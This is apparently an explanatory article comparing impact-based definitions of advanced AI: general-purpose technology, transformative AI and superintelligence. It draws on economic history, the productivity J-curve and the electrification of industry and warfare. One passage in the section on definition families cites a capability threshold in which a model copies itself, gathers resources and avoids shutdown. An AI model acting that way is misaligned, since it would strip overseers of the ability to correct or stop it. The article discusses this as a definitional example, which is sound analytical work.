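# Defining advanced AI by its effects on society: general-purpose technology, transformative AI and machine superintelligence compared

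## Ways of defining advanced AI, and those that look at its effects

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of computing techniques for making machines behave intelligently. "Advanced AI" is a loose name for the most capable systems these techniques have produced or may one day produce. Researchers and companies have coined dozens of stricter terms, including "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly a machine as versatile as a human mind), "superintelligence" and "transformative AI". Most of these terms describe how a machine thinks, how engineers built it or what it can do. A smaller group describes how the machine affects society, whatever its design. By these definitions, AI is advanced if it changes the economy, warfare or daily life enough. Such a definition is a *sociotechnical-change definition*, or simply a definition by effects.

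The choice of definition matters because people forecast, invest and legislate with these terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median estimate gave "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, an even chance of arriving by 2047. For "full automation of labor" the median date was 2116, 69 years later, though most readers would take the two phrases to mean much the same thing. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and people then checked the citations against the originals.) Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since the study adds that people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different dates.

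### Four families of definition

In 2023 Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar of AI governance, collected 101 definitions of 69 terms in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. He sorted the definitions into four families by the feature of AI that each one focuses on.

The oldest family of definitions describes advanced AI by its form. "Strong AI", for example, means a suitably programmed computer that is a mind rather than an imitation of one. The second family defines advanced AI by its development pathway, the scientific route that is supposed to lead to it. Maas counts at least eleven such routes, including whole-brain emulation, in which software models a brain in fine detail. The third family uses societal impact. Its best-known example is "transformative AI", originally defined as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial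 revolution. The last family uses critical capabilities, specific powers that could have extreme consequences whatever else the system can or cannot do. One example is a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people make a focused effort to stop it.

The borders between these categories are less firm than they appear. Maas lists about twenty definitions of AGI under form and three more under societal impact, one of which describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under critical capability he lists "high-level machine intelligence", in one version machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions compare machines with workers, and neither mentions any change in society. The AGI definition belongs under societal impact only if we assume that such machines would upend the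 labour market, which is a reasonable economic assumption but not part of the definition.

By contrast, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI entirely by form. Its standard is the mental versatility of a well-educated adult, which it tests across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation. A machine could score 100 percent without any firm using it, and one that scored unevenly across the ten areas could still put a whole profession out of work.

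A more recent classification, which covers only AGI, shows how this difference affects the assessment of a current claim. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts AGI definitions by what each counts as the achievement, such as task performance, efficiency in learning new skills, or the replacement of human labour. He then uses each group to assess the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. It could not be judged under the economic definitions because nobody had supplied evidence about the replacement of labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise can't settle whether AGI has arrived. It does show that test scores, however high, are the wrong sort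 of evidence for a definition based on AI's effects on work.

### Defining AI to build it, to study it or to regulate it

Maas thinks it is better to ask what somebody wants a definition for than to look for one correct definition, and he gives three purposes.

The first purpose is to help researchers build AI. Definitions by form or by pathway suit this purpose, because researchers need to agree on what belongs to their field, what its long-range goals are and which steps might lead there. A definition by effects is of little use in a laboratory, because an engineer can't work out what to make from a goal such as "a change like the Industrial Revolution".

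The second purpose is to study what AI does to the world. Economists and political scientists look at AI from the outside, together with the people who develop, maintain and use it. Maas holds that definitions by societal impact or by critical capability generally serve this purpose better. With definitions by effects, researchers don't have to guess which technical route will succeed, and they can more easily compare AI with earlier technologies whose consequences historians have already measured.

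Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, give another reason. AI could change society profoundly without human-level cognition, but terms such as "human-level AI" imply that the systems most worth worrying about are those that resemble us. Their example is mass surveillance, which was already feasible for a government with enough money and might permanently change how well authoritarian states can suppress dissent. They grant that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology, but someone watching only for a human-like machine would miss it.

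The third purpose is to regulate AI, where a bad definition can do lasting damage. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) notes that lawmakers reuse definitions from one law to the next, so a carelessly scoped one has unintended consequences when officials enforce it. Maas gives older examples. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without technically placing them in orbit. In both cases, the drafters regulated a proxy for what worried them, and the proxy stopped matching that concern.

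A definition by effects directly addresses what people care about, but it doesn't avoid this trouble, because a regulator usually wants to know before a system's release whether a rule applies to it, and effects may become clear only afterwards. Maas therefore finds critical capabilities the most promising basis for regulation. He seems to have kept that view in his 2025 book on global AI governance, judging by Chesterman's (2026) review, *Architecture Without an Architect?*. In the book, Maas uses the study of societal change to suggest which technologies deserve regulators' scarce attention. As targets for the rules themselves, he prefers capabilities to techniques, because techniques often have both civilian and military uses or don't match any identifiable harm. A definition by effects can therefore help regulators decide which technologies to examine, even where it would work poorly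 in a statute.

### The six terms in the impact family

Maas places six terms in the societal impact family. A *general-purpose technology* has very broad and deep effects, as electricity did. A *general-purpose military transformation* is the slow change in military effectiveness that follows from such a technology. *Transformative AI*, as originally defined, brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Radically transformative AI* is a later term for the highest level of a graded scale. *AGI*, in its economic definition, is AI that outperforms or replaces humans in valuable work. *Machine superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities and can also bring revolutionary advances on very short timescales.

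Plain "superintelligence" belongs to the family of definitions by form, because its usual definitions describe only how far the machine surpasses human minds. Maas also lists one version among the definitions by effects, because it has a second clause about the advances the machine could bring, after one about its abilities.

### Five questions for comparing them

Two people can both say that AI will "transform society" and mean events of very different size. The following questions bring such differences into the open:

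- *What does the term refer to?* It may be a single system, a whole technology, or a historical process that unfolds over decades.
- *What kind of change does it require?* Some definitions look only at economic output. Others look at military power, at human labour, or at most important aspects of life together.
- *How large must the change be?* The size at which a definition counts as met is its *threshold*. "A tenfold acceleration" gives a number to check, whereas "radical changes" leaves the matter to judgement.
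- *Compared with what?* The yardstick may be an event in the past, the present rate of economic growth, or the performance of human workers.
- *Must the change have happened, or is it enough that it could?* A *realised-effect* definition is met when society has changed. A *potential-effect* definition is met as soon as a system exists that could cause the change.

The last question is easy to overlook because it often depends on a single verb. Transformative AI in its original sense "precipitates" a transition, while machine superintelligence need only be "capable of" bringing about its advances. Years may separate the two conditions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; firms then build it into widely used products and routines; and it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security only later.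 The spread from invention to general use is called *diffusion*, and it can be slow. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. The RAND authors doubt that AI must take as long, since software spreads over existing networks, and they point out that the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Having many users is still some way from a measurable change in the economy. The distinction between capability and effect explains how a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

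### Measuring economic change

Several of the thresholds concern economic growth. One measure of the world economy's size is *gross world product*, the total value of the goods and services produced worldwide in a year. It is the global counterpart of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), and economists normally adjust for inflation when comparing one year with another.

The *growth rate*, $g$, is the proportion by which output rises in a year. Because each year's growth builds on the last, output after $t$ years is the starting amount multiplied by $(1+g)^t$. The *doubling time* $T$ is the number of years after which that multiplier reaches 2. Setting $(1+g)^T = 2$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

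$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows at 3 percent a year ($g = 0.03$). Its doubling time is 0.693 divided by 0.0296, or about 23 years, and after ten years it produces 134 units. If the growth rate rises tenfold, to 30 percent, the doubling time falls to about 2.6 years, and after ten years the economy produces about 1,379 units. A tenfold rise in the *growth rate* is therefore different from a tenfold rise in *output*. Output takes almost nine years to rise tenfold at 30 percent growth, and about 78 years at 3 percent.

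Long-run charts of output often use a logarithmic scale, on which steady growth appears as a straight line and a bend means that the growth rate has changed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot about four thousand years of world GDP on this scale, and the line turns sharply upward around the Industrial Revolution. People who use that revolution as a yardstick for AI usually have this bend in mind, more than any particular level of wealth.

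An economy can produce more because it has more workers and machines, or because it gets more out of those it has, and growth figures don't distinguish between the two. The usual measure of technology's contribution to growth is *total factor productivity*, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. To estimate its growth, economists subtract the growth of the inputs from the growth of output, weighting each input by its share of income. Suppose that in the economy growing at 3 percent, the stock of capital (machines, buildings, software) also grows by 3 percent a year and hours worked grow by 1.5 percent, and that capital receives a third of all income and labour two thirds. Capital then accounts for one percentage point of growth (a third of 3) and labour for another (two thirds of 1.5). The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity.

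Total factor productivity is calculated as a remainder, so it includes any errors in measuring the other quantities. It can also miss effects of AI that come through investment. If companies spent heavily on data centres and the economy grew only in proportion to the added capital, gross world product would rise but total factor productivity would not change.

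## AI as a general-purpose technology

Total factor productivity summarizes all technology in one number, which doesn't show which inventions raised it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed looking at particular technologies instead in their paper *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*, which circulated from 1992 and was published in a journal in 1995. They observed that in each period a few inventions are used in most parts of the economy and seem to account for much of its growth. They called these inventions general-purpose technologies and gave the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples.

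Many economists now consider AI a general-purpose technology, or expect it to become one. This is one of the more modest claims about AI's effects on society, because AI could be a general-purpose technology without matching a human mind or bringing anything like a second Industrial Revolution.

### The 1995 definition and its feedback loop

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identified three features of general-purpose technologies. These technologies are pervasive, meaning that many sectors use them. They keep improving long after their introduction. They also make research more productive in the sectors that adopt them, so each improvement leads those sectors to make inventions of their own, a feature Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called "innovational complementarity".

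Suppose a manufacturer releases a faster, cheaper chip. A lathe maker now finds it worthwhile to design a computer-controlled model, which would have cost too much with the old chip. Sales of the new lathes increase demand for chips, so the chip manufacturer can afford to develop a better one. That chip makes further inventions worthwhile, in lathes but also in cars and telephones.

In symbols, let $z$ be the quality of the general-purpose technology and $a_i$ the level of technology in adopting sector $i$. How far each sector develops its own technology depends on $z$, and how far the supplier develops $z$ depends on all the sectors together:

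$$a_i = r_i(z), \qquad z = R(a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

All these functions are increasing, so progress on either side encourages progress on the other. The process stops when neither side would gain from a further step, given what the other has done.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg showed that in an ordinary market, innovation in a general-purpose technology and its applications tends to stop too early. Suppose a better chip would cost 12 million dollars to develop and would be worth 1 million to each of 20 industries, for a net gain to society of 8 million. If the manufacturer can capture only half of the benefit through its prices, it would earn 10 million and lose 2 million, so it doesn't develop the chip. A lathe maker considering a redesign to use such chips has a similar problem, because its orders would help pay for chips that benefit the other 19 industries, while those industries contribute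 nothing to the redesign. A general-purpose technology can therefore arrive late and spread slowly even when everyone would be better off moving sooner.

### How many technologies qualify?

In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar define a general-purpose technology as a single, recognisable technology that starts with much room for improvement, comes into wide use, has many different uses and creates many spillovers. "Spillovers" is broader than Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's third feature because it includes effects on society and politics as well as on research. They counted 24 such technologies in history, from the domestication of plants around 9000 BC, through writing, bronze, the water wheel, printing, railways and the computer, to nanotechnology. Their list includes ways of organising work, such as the factory system and mass production,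 but does not include AI.

The same three economists later replaced the short definition with a checklist. According to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a general-purpose technology has six characteristics:

- It develops alongside a cluster of supporting technologies. Engineers use computers, for example, to design the chips for better computers.
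- It enables many later inventions that are not part of it, as electricity enabled the computer.
- Some of those inventions change economic, social or political structures.
- It has no close substitutes.
- It has many uses, or one use that most of the economy needs, as with railways.
- It begins in a crude form and grows more complex.

Faster economic growth is deliberately left off the list, though other economists include it. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, studied how the American economy reacted to electricity and information technology, and elsewhere they defined the term as a new method of producing and inventing "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues object that this settles by definition a question that economists should investigate. Their counterexample is the laser. Astronomers, hospitals and shops use lasers,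 and many inventions would be impossible without them, yet the economy absorbed them without great disruption because they fitted into existing ways of working.

The term "general-purpose technology" is therefore a borderline case among the impact-based definitions where Maas places it. Jovanovic and Rousseau's wording clearly defines such a technology by its effects. Under the checklist, the relevant effects are mostly on other technologies, and a technology could meet the criteria without a visible effect on growth statistics.

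Under either wording, a technology qualifies only once the change has happened. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the right features, but engineers haven't made them efficient enough for general use, so Bekar and colleagues exclude them. There is no exact date when a technology qualifies. They write that the electronic computer clearly wasn't a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that people can reasonably disagree about when it became one.

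The category's loose boundary has drawn criticism. The economic historian Alexander Field, whom Bekar and colleagues quote at length, argued in 2011 that the category separates the wrong things. The cotton gin had one purpose but arguably raised productivity a great deal, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and has contributed very little. Mokyr (2006) had already raised a similar doubt in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asking why the list should include the wheel and the engine but not the ball-bearing, the pulley or the lever.

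Bekar and colleagues answer that the theory never claimed that only general-purpose technologies matter, so the cotton gin is no counterexample. They exclude the felt-tipped pen because it has close substitutes. Both answers are fair, but the second depends on how broadly one describes the technology, since writing as a whole has no close substitute. Similarly, AI as a whole body of techniques passes this test far more easily than any single chatbot would.

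Field also doubted that steam, electricity and computers have enough history in common to share a category. Bekar and colleagues defend the category by comparing it with other abstractions economists use. Monopolies differ in countless ways, but the label still helps explain how they set prices. This argument supports using the category to build theories, but it gives less support to predicting AI's timetable from the history of electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that American firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, and that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era.

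Whether a technology is general-purpose is also a poor guide to how large a change it brings. Mokyr notes that Lipsey and his co-authors did not think general-purpose technologies drove the Industrial Revolution. Steam power was the only one they associated with the years from 1760 to 1830, and they judged its role relatively minor.

### Electrification in American factories

Economists who expect AI to spread slowly usually cite the electrification of industry. The standard account is "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. By 1990, companies had spent heavily on computers for years, and economists were puzzled to find no sign of it in national productivity figures. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, which generates electric current.

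Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881, according to a History News Network summary of David's argument. Yet in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes, and 8 percent of those in towns, had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. David estimated that it took roughly another two decades for electricity to reach half of homes and supply half of factories' mechanical power.

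The layout of factories accounts for much of the delay. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a central shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to every machine. Builders stacked the floors around the engine to keep the belts short. The machines that needed the most power stood nearest the shaft, whatever their place in the production process. At first, many owners who bought an electric motor replaced the steam engine with it and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little.

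The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which Bekar and colleagues see as one of the foundations of Henry Ford's assembly line. This layout required new buildings, new machine tools and managers who knew how to run such a plant, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still made money. Between 1919 and 1929, with the change well advanced, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year.

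The delay was almost 40 years if counted from the generating stations of 1881, but the figure depends on the starting point. *Economic Transformations* gives much weight to the practical dynamo of 1867, which would make the delay more than 50 years, while Jovanovic and Rousseau begin the electrical era in 1894, which makes it 25. Field thought the critical invention was the steam turbine. A starting date for AI is no easier to choose, so electrification is better evidence about why a delay occurs than about how long the next one will be.

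### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. To get much from a general-purpose technology, a company has to train its staff, redesign its procedures and reorganise its departments. These are investments, because they cost money now and pay off later, but they are intangible and national accounts mostly leave them out. The economist Chad Syverson (2026) compares a team of employees that builds an office block with a team that redesigns the company to make good use of AI. Statisticians count the office block as output, but they record the second team's wages as a cost and count no output from its work.

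Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity at first. Later the error reverses. The redesigned organisation helps to produce goods, but statisticians don't count it as an input, so the economy seems to produce more from the same resources. On a graph, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

Growth accounting gives the size of the error. Let $I$ be a year's intangible investment and $U$ the stock that has built up from past investment. Write $g_I$ and $g_U$ for their growth rates, $s_I$ for the value of the investment relative to measured output and $s_U$ for the earnings of the stock relative to measured output. Then, approximately,

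$$\text{measured productivity growth} - \text{true productivity growth} = s_U\, g_U - s_I\, g_I$$

Suppose that early on, intangible investment equals 2 percent of output and grows by 50 percent a year, while the small existing stock of intangibles earns 0.5 percent of output and grows by 40 percent a year. The error in measured productivity growth is $0.005 \times 0.4 - 0.02 \times 0.5 = -0.008$, so official figures understate growth by 0.8 percentage points. Years later, investment might equal 5 percent of output and grow by 3 percent a year, while the stock earns 8 percent of output and grows by 10 percent a year. The error is then $0.08 \times 0.1 - 0.05 \times 0.03 = 0.0065$, so the figures overstate growth by 0.65 percentage points.

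Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) applied this reasoning to American data in *The Productivity J-Curve*. After they adjusted for intangible investment connected with computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official measures. Syverson adds that for some technologies the understatement could last well over a decade.

The J-curve makes it harder to tell whether a technology is succeeding. Weak productivity figures could mean that AI is a disappointment, or that it is a general-purpose technology requiring a large investment that the figures don't capture and that will pay off later. Syverson says it is too early to place AI on the curve with much precision. Theory doesn't settle the matter, because a general-purpose technology need not produce a dip followed by a surge. Bekar and colleagues point out that only the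 early formal models made this pattern inevitable, and that those models relied on unrealistic assumptions, such as that everyone recognises a general-purpose technology when it arrives and can predict its value over its whole lifetime.

Past booms connected with general-purpose technologies give a rough idea of the eventual gain. According to Syverson, they raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. One extra point for ten years leaves output per hour about 10 percent higher than it would have been, and 1.5 extra points for twenty years leave it about 35 percent higher. Either gain makes a country noticeably richer, but the increase in the growth rate is far smaller than a tenfold rise.

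### Testing whether AI qualifies

Tests for whether a technology is general-purpose are hard to design. In 2004 the economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test electricity. They reasoned that if electricity was a general-purpose technology, inventors in many different fields should have cited electrical patents. But electrical patents drew fewer citations than others, from a narrower range of fields and for a shorter time, so they concluded that electricity didn't fit the usual definitions.

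Bekar and colleagues reply that citations record legal links between inventions, which differ from technical dependence. The inventor of a washing machine has no reason to cite electricity, although the machine is useless without it. Many of the chemical patents that scored well also relied on electricity. Moser and Nicholas also had to leave out computers and communications for lack of data. Their numbers may be accurate, but electricity is the most familiar example of a general-purpose technology, so its failure on their test more likely reflects a flaw in the test.

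In *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?* (2023), Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis used job advertisements to compare machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in data, with other emerging technologies. They examined which skills employers asked for, and in which industries and kinds of job. Wide demand across industries suggests that a technology is used pervasively, and demand for researchers with the skill suggests that adopting sectors are inventing with it. They found that a cluster of machine learning and related data-science tools looked relatively likely to become a general-purpose technology. The data predate the chatbot boom, and job advertisements show only what employers hope to do.

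*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Daniel Rock and two co-authors, examined large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The title uses "GPT" to mean both "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of language model, and "general-purpose technology". The researchers took a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks, and had both people and GPT-4 label each task. A task counted as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality.

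About 80 percent of American workers were in occupations where language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and 19 percent were in occupations where they could affect at least half. A language model alone could speed up about 15 percent of all tasks, but with additional software built around it, the figure rose to between 47 and 56 percent. Most of the estimated effect thus depended on products that other people had yet to make, which is the complementary innovation that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. The study does not estimate whether anyone would make those products or whether employers would buy them, so it measures potential effects, while the definition requires effects that have already happened.

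In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, published an assessment of generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. Its economists Flavio Calvino, Daniel Haerle and Sarah Liu reviewed existing evidence on pervasiveness, improvement and the spawning of new inventions. They concluded that generative AI appears to have all three, although it is at an early stage and gains in national productivity may take time.

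These studies suggest that AI is probably a general-purpose technology. The evidence is strongest for its continuing improvement and its range of possible uses. It is weaker for complementary innovation, because new products and ways of working take longest to appear and are hardest to count. In August 2026, Syverson still called AI "plausibly" the newest general-purpose technology.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

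In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further and argue that this is the right way to think about AI for the foreseeable future. By "normal" they mean that people can keep AI under control as a tool, and that people and institutions will largely set the pace at which it changes society. They don't mean that its effects will be small, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They reject the view of AI as a separate species or an uncontrollable superintelligence, both as a prediction and as a guide to policy.

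Much of the argument rests on a sequence close to the RAND study's three stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people start to use them. Organisations and laws change enough for the economy to benefit only after that. Progress in the first step can be very fast without speeding up the last. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to move slowly, because errors there are dangerous and regulators demand evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor cite David's factory example in support and expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades.

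Rapid adoption is weaker counter-evidence than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most of them used it only occasionally, so it was involved in between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all working hours.

Critics answered that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the number of people using a technology reveals little about how deeply they use it. They gave the example of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these became available in ChatGPT, very few of its users used them on a given day.

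The example is weaker than it first appears, because an AI supplier can change what millions of people use overnight, which no maker of electric motors could do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that under 1 percent of non-paying users used reasoning each day before the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Within days of the launch the share had reached 7 percent, because the new system switched reasoning on automatically when a question seemed to need it. The electrical precedent still seems a good one for changes in how a hospital or a factory organises its work.

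Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* with some of their strongest critics, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will behave as a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning roughly a machine that could take over all kinds of human intellectual work. They also agreed that such a machine, if built and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology. They disagreed mainly about whether strong AGI is near, and whether progress towards it would be quick or meet the same obstacles as other technologies. The history of electricity is evidence about those obstacles, but not about how near strong AGI is.

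### Can a general-purpose technology do the inventing?

The most serious reason to rank AI above electricity and steam is that AI might automate invention. Electric motors made new inventions possible, but engineers still had to come up with them. If AI could do that work too, the feedback loop between the technology and its adopters would no longer be limited by the pace of human research, and the long delays seen with earlier technologies might be a poor guide to AI.

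Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, conclude that generative AI resembles both a general-purpose technology and an "invention in the method of invention", economists' term for a technology that improves research. They compare three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity while people were buying it, but its effect on growth faded once everybody had one. The dynamo, a general-purpose technology, had a longer effect because it kept improving and kept prompting new products. The microscope, an invention in the method of invention, let scientists discover things they could not otherwise have seen. Baily and colleagues see generative AI's resemblance to the dynamo and the microscope as an encouraging sign for productivity, but warn that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies. The IMF's *A New Industrial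 Revolution?* (2025) also judges AI likely to be both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention, and says its full effects will require broad reorganisation and time.

On this view, AI can help with research and still be a general-purpose technology. Computers also help with research, and Bekar and colleagues describe, under their first characteristic, how the computer improves the tools that engineers use to make better computers. But the microscope and the computer made human researchers more productive without replacing them. Replacing them would be a larger step, which no previous general-purpose technology has taken.

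Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that ideas are seldom the only thing in short supply. A drug still has to go through trials in patients, and much of what a company knows about its own work is unwritten, so a machine would have to learn it on the job, no faster than the work gets done. This argument is persuasive for medicine and manufacturing, but less so for software and AI research itself, where a program can run many experiments within a data centre. The results of growth models with automated research depend largely on how much the remaining slow steps hold back the fast ones.

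AI would still count as a general-purpose technology under every definition even if it completely automated research, because none of the definitions requires a human inventor or limits the speed or size of the change. Syverson says some enthusiasts predict that AI will raise productivity growth by 5 to 10 percentage points a year, an increase no economy has ever recorded. Such an AI would still be pervasive, improve over time and prompt new inventions. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore sets only a minimum for its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will stay within the historical range is a separate forecast that needs its own evidence.

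## AI as a source of military and state power

Governments care about general-purpose technologies partly because they affect military power, which productivity figures don't measure. Electric motors, radios and computers raise a country's output and also equip its armed forces, so a state that is slow to adopt them may become weaker than its rivals. Political scientists have written two definitions based on this kind of change, one for a type of technology and one for the historical process that such a technology sets off.

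### Strategic general-purpose technologies

Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), defines a "strategic general-purpose technology" as a general-purpose technology that could deliver vast economic value and substantially affect national security, so that states, firms and researchers all have a political interest in it. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI quotes her wording and lists the term as a variant of general-purpose technology.

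Leung adds a condition to each half of the definition. Developers must be able to capture the economic value, or firms would have no reason to pursue the technology without state help. This excludes transport infrastructure, which raises national income in the long run but at first behaves like a public good. The effect on security can be military, as when satellites improved American reconnaissance during the Cold War. The technology can also endanger the public or the state through malicious use, accidents or "structural" risks, which build up when everyone has strong reasons to pursue a technology and much weaker reasons to coordinate on its side effects.

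Leung rated seven technologies by these standards:

| Technology | Economic value | Security relevance | General purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | High | High | Moderate |
| Biotechnology | High | High | High |
| Cryptography | High | High | High |
| Nanotechnology | Unclear | Unclear | High |
| Lasers | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Microprocessors | High | Low | High |
| Nuclear technology | High | High | Low |

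She chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography as her historical cases because they scored highest overall. Some of the ratings are open to dispute. In *Engines of Power*, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021) describe how computers spread through military simulations, logistics and weapons control, which is hard to reconcile with a low security rating for microprocessors. They also argue that aircraft technology has too few uses to be general-purpose.

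Leung's choice of cases matters because she used them to predict the politics of AI. In her cases, governments and firms invested in the technology, and as it matured the state tried to keep it from foreign adversaries. She therefore expected AI companies to face more legal restrictions, particularly export controls. She also expected some companies to refuse on ethical grounds to work with the state, others to sell to it readily, and researchers to lose influence. If aerospace and cryptography are poor examples of general-purpose technologies, they are weaker evidence for these forecasts.

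The definition depends on the effects AI could have, so AI could meet it before any army had gained from using the technology. It has no numerical threshold, so applying the words "vast" and "substantially" requires judgement.

### General-purpose military transformations

Ding and Dafoe's own concept is the general-purpose military transformation, the gradual process by which a general-purpose technology changes military effectiveness. *Military effectiveness* is the process by which armed forces turn resources into fighting power. It is the military counterpart of productivity, so an army that merely doubles in size has not become more effective. The technology changes military effectiveness through many separate military innovations and by making industry at home more productive. The transformation ends when the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses.

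From the economics of general-purpose technologies, Ding and Dafoe derived four expectations:

- The technology reaches the armed forces through many different uses, most of which nobody foresees.
- It also strengthens them indirectly, because factories can produce more for a war.
- The largest effects come only after decades.
- The militaries that gain most are those with a strong civilian industry in the technology to draw on. Ding and Dafoe call this the *industrial dependency hypothesis*.

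The last expectation contradicts the political scientists Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, who argued that commercial technologies spread quickly from leading countries to the rest, which would narrow military gaps. Ding and Dafoe reply that reorganising a navy around electricity is harder than buying a dynamo.

### The electrification of warfare

Ding and Dafoe tested these expectations on electricity, mainly from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. They compared it with the submarine, which arrived in the same period and changed naval warfare but was not a general-purpose technology.

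Electricity's military uses were less dramatic than the war-winning weapon many contemporaries expected. The inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch, and a magazine in 1911 predicted that by 1950 waves of electricity would destroy targets hundreds of miles away. In practice, searchlights helped defend forts and harbours against night attacks, commanders coordinated large armies by telegraph and telephone, and electrical instruments let one officer aim and fire all of a battleship's heavy guns together. British radio intelligence tracked German submarines and read German diplomatic messages. Even specialists missed much of this. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who spent his career promoting electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

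The evidence for the indirect route through industry is less conclusive. Electrified factories could mass-produce weapons as well as cars. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Cheap electricity helped, but so did wartime budgets, and the case study doesn't separate their effects. Ding and Dafoe also cite one study of five industrial countries that casts doubt on whether electrification raised productivity as much as economists usually assume.

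The delays were long even in the navies that moved first. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy adopted wireless telegraphy in 1900 but still had only a patchy global network by 1914. Air forces took longer. Aeroplanes first carried radios late in the First World War, to little effect, and Germany did not fit its whole air force with them until 1938. Hertz also discovered that radio waves reflect, but radar, which relies on this, became important only in the Second World War. Submarines spread much faster. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them by 1913.

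Some of the delay was organisational. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because captains had been masters of their ships at sea and radio let officials on land give them orders.

Ding and Dafoe's dates do not fit their argument neatly. They trace the electric firing of guns to a motor invented in 1886, although the British navy had introduced electric firing in the early 1870s. Their example of late adoption by armies is the American minigun, an electrically driven machine gun of the 1950s, which looks more like a new weapon than a delayed use of an old one. Their evidence on radio is stronger because they follow the same equipment from one service to another.

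### Why industry mattered more than single weapons

To test the industrial dependency hypothesis, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia. The Russian military supported new technology. It paid for electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them in 1877, and in 1904 it became the first military to jam enemy radio in combat.

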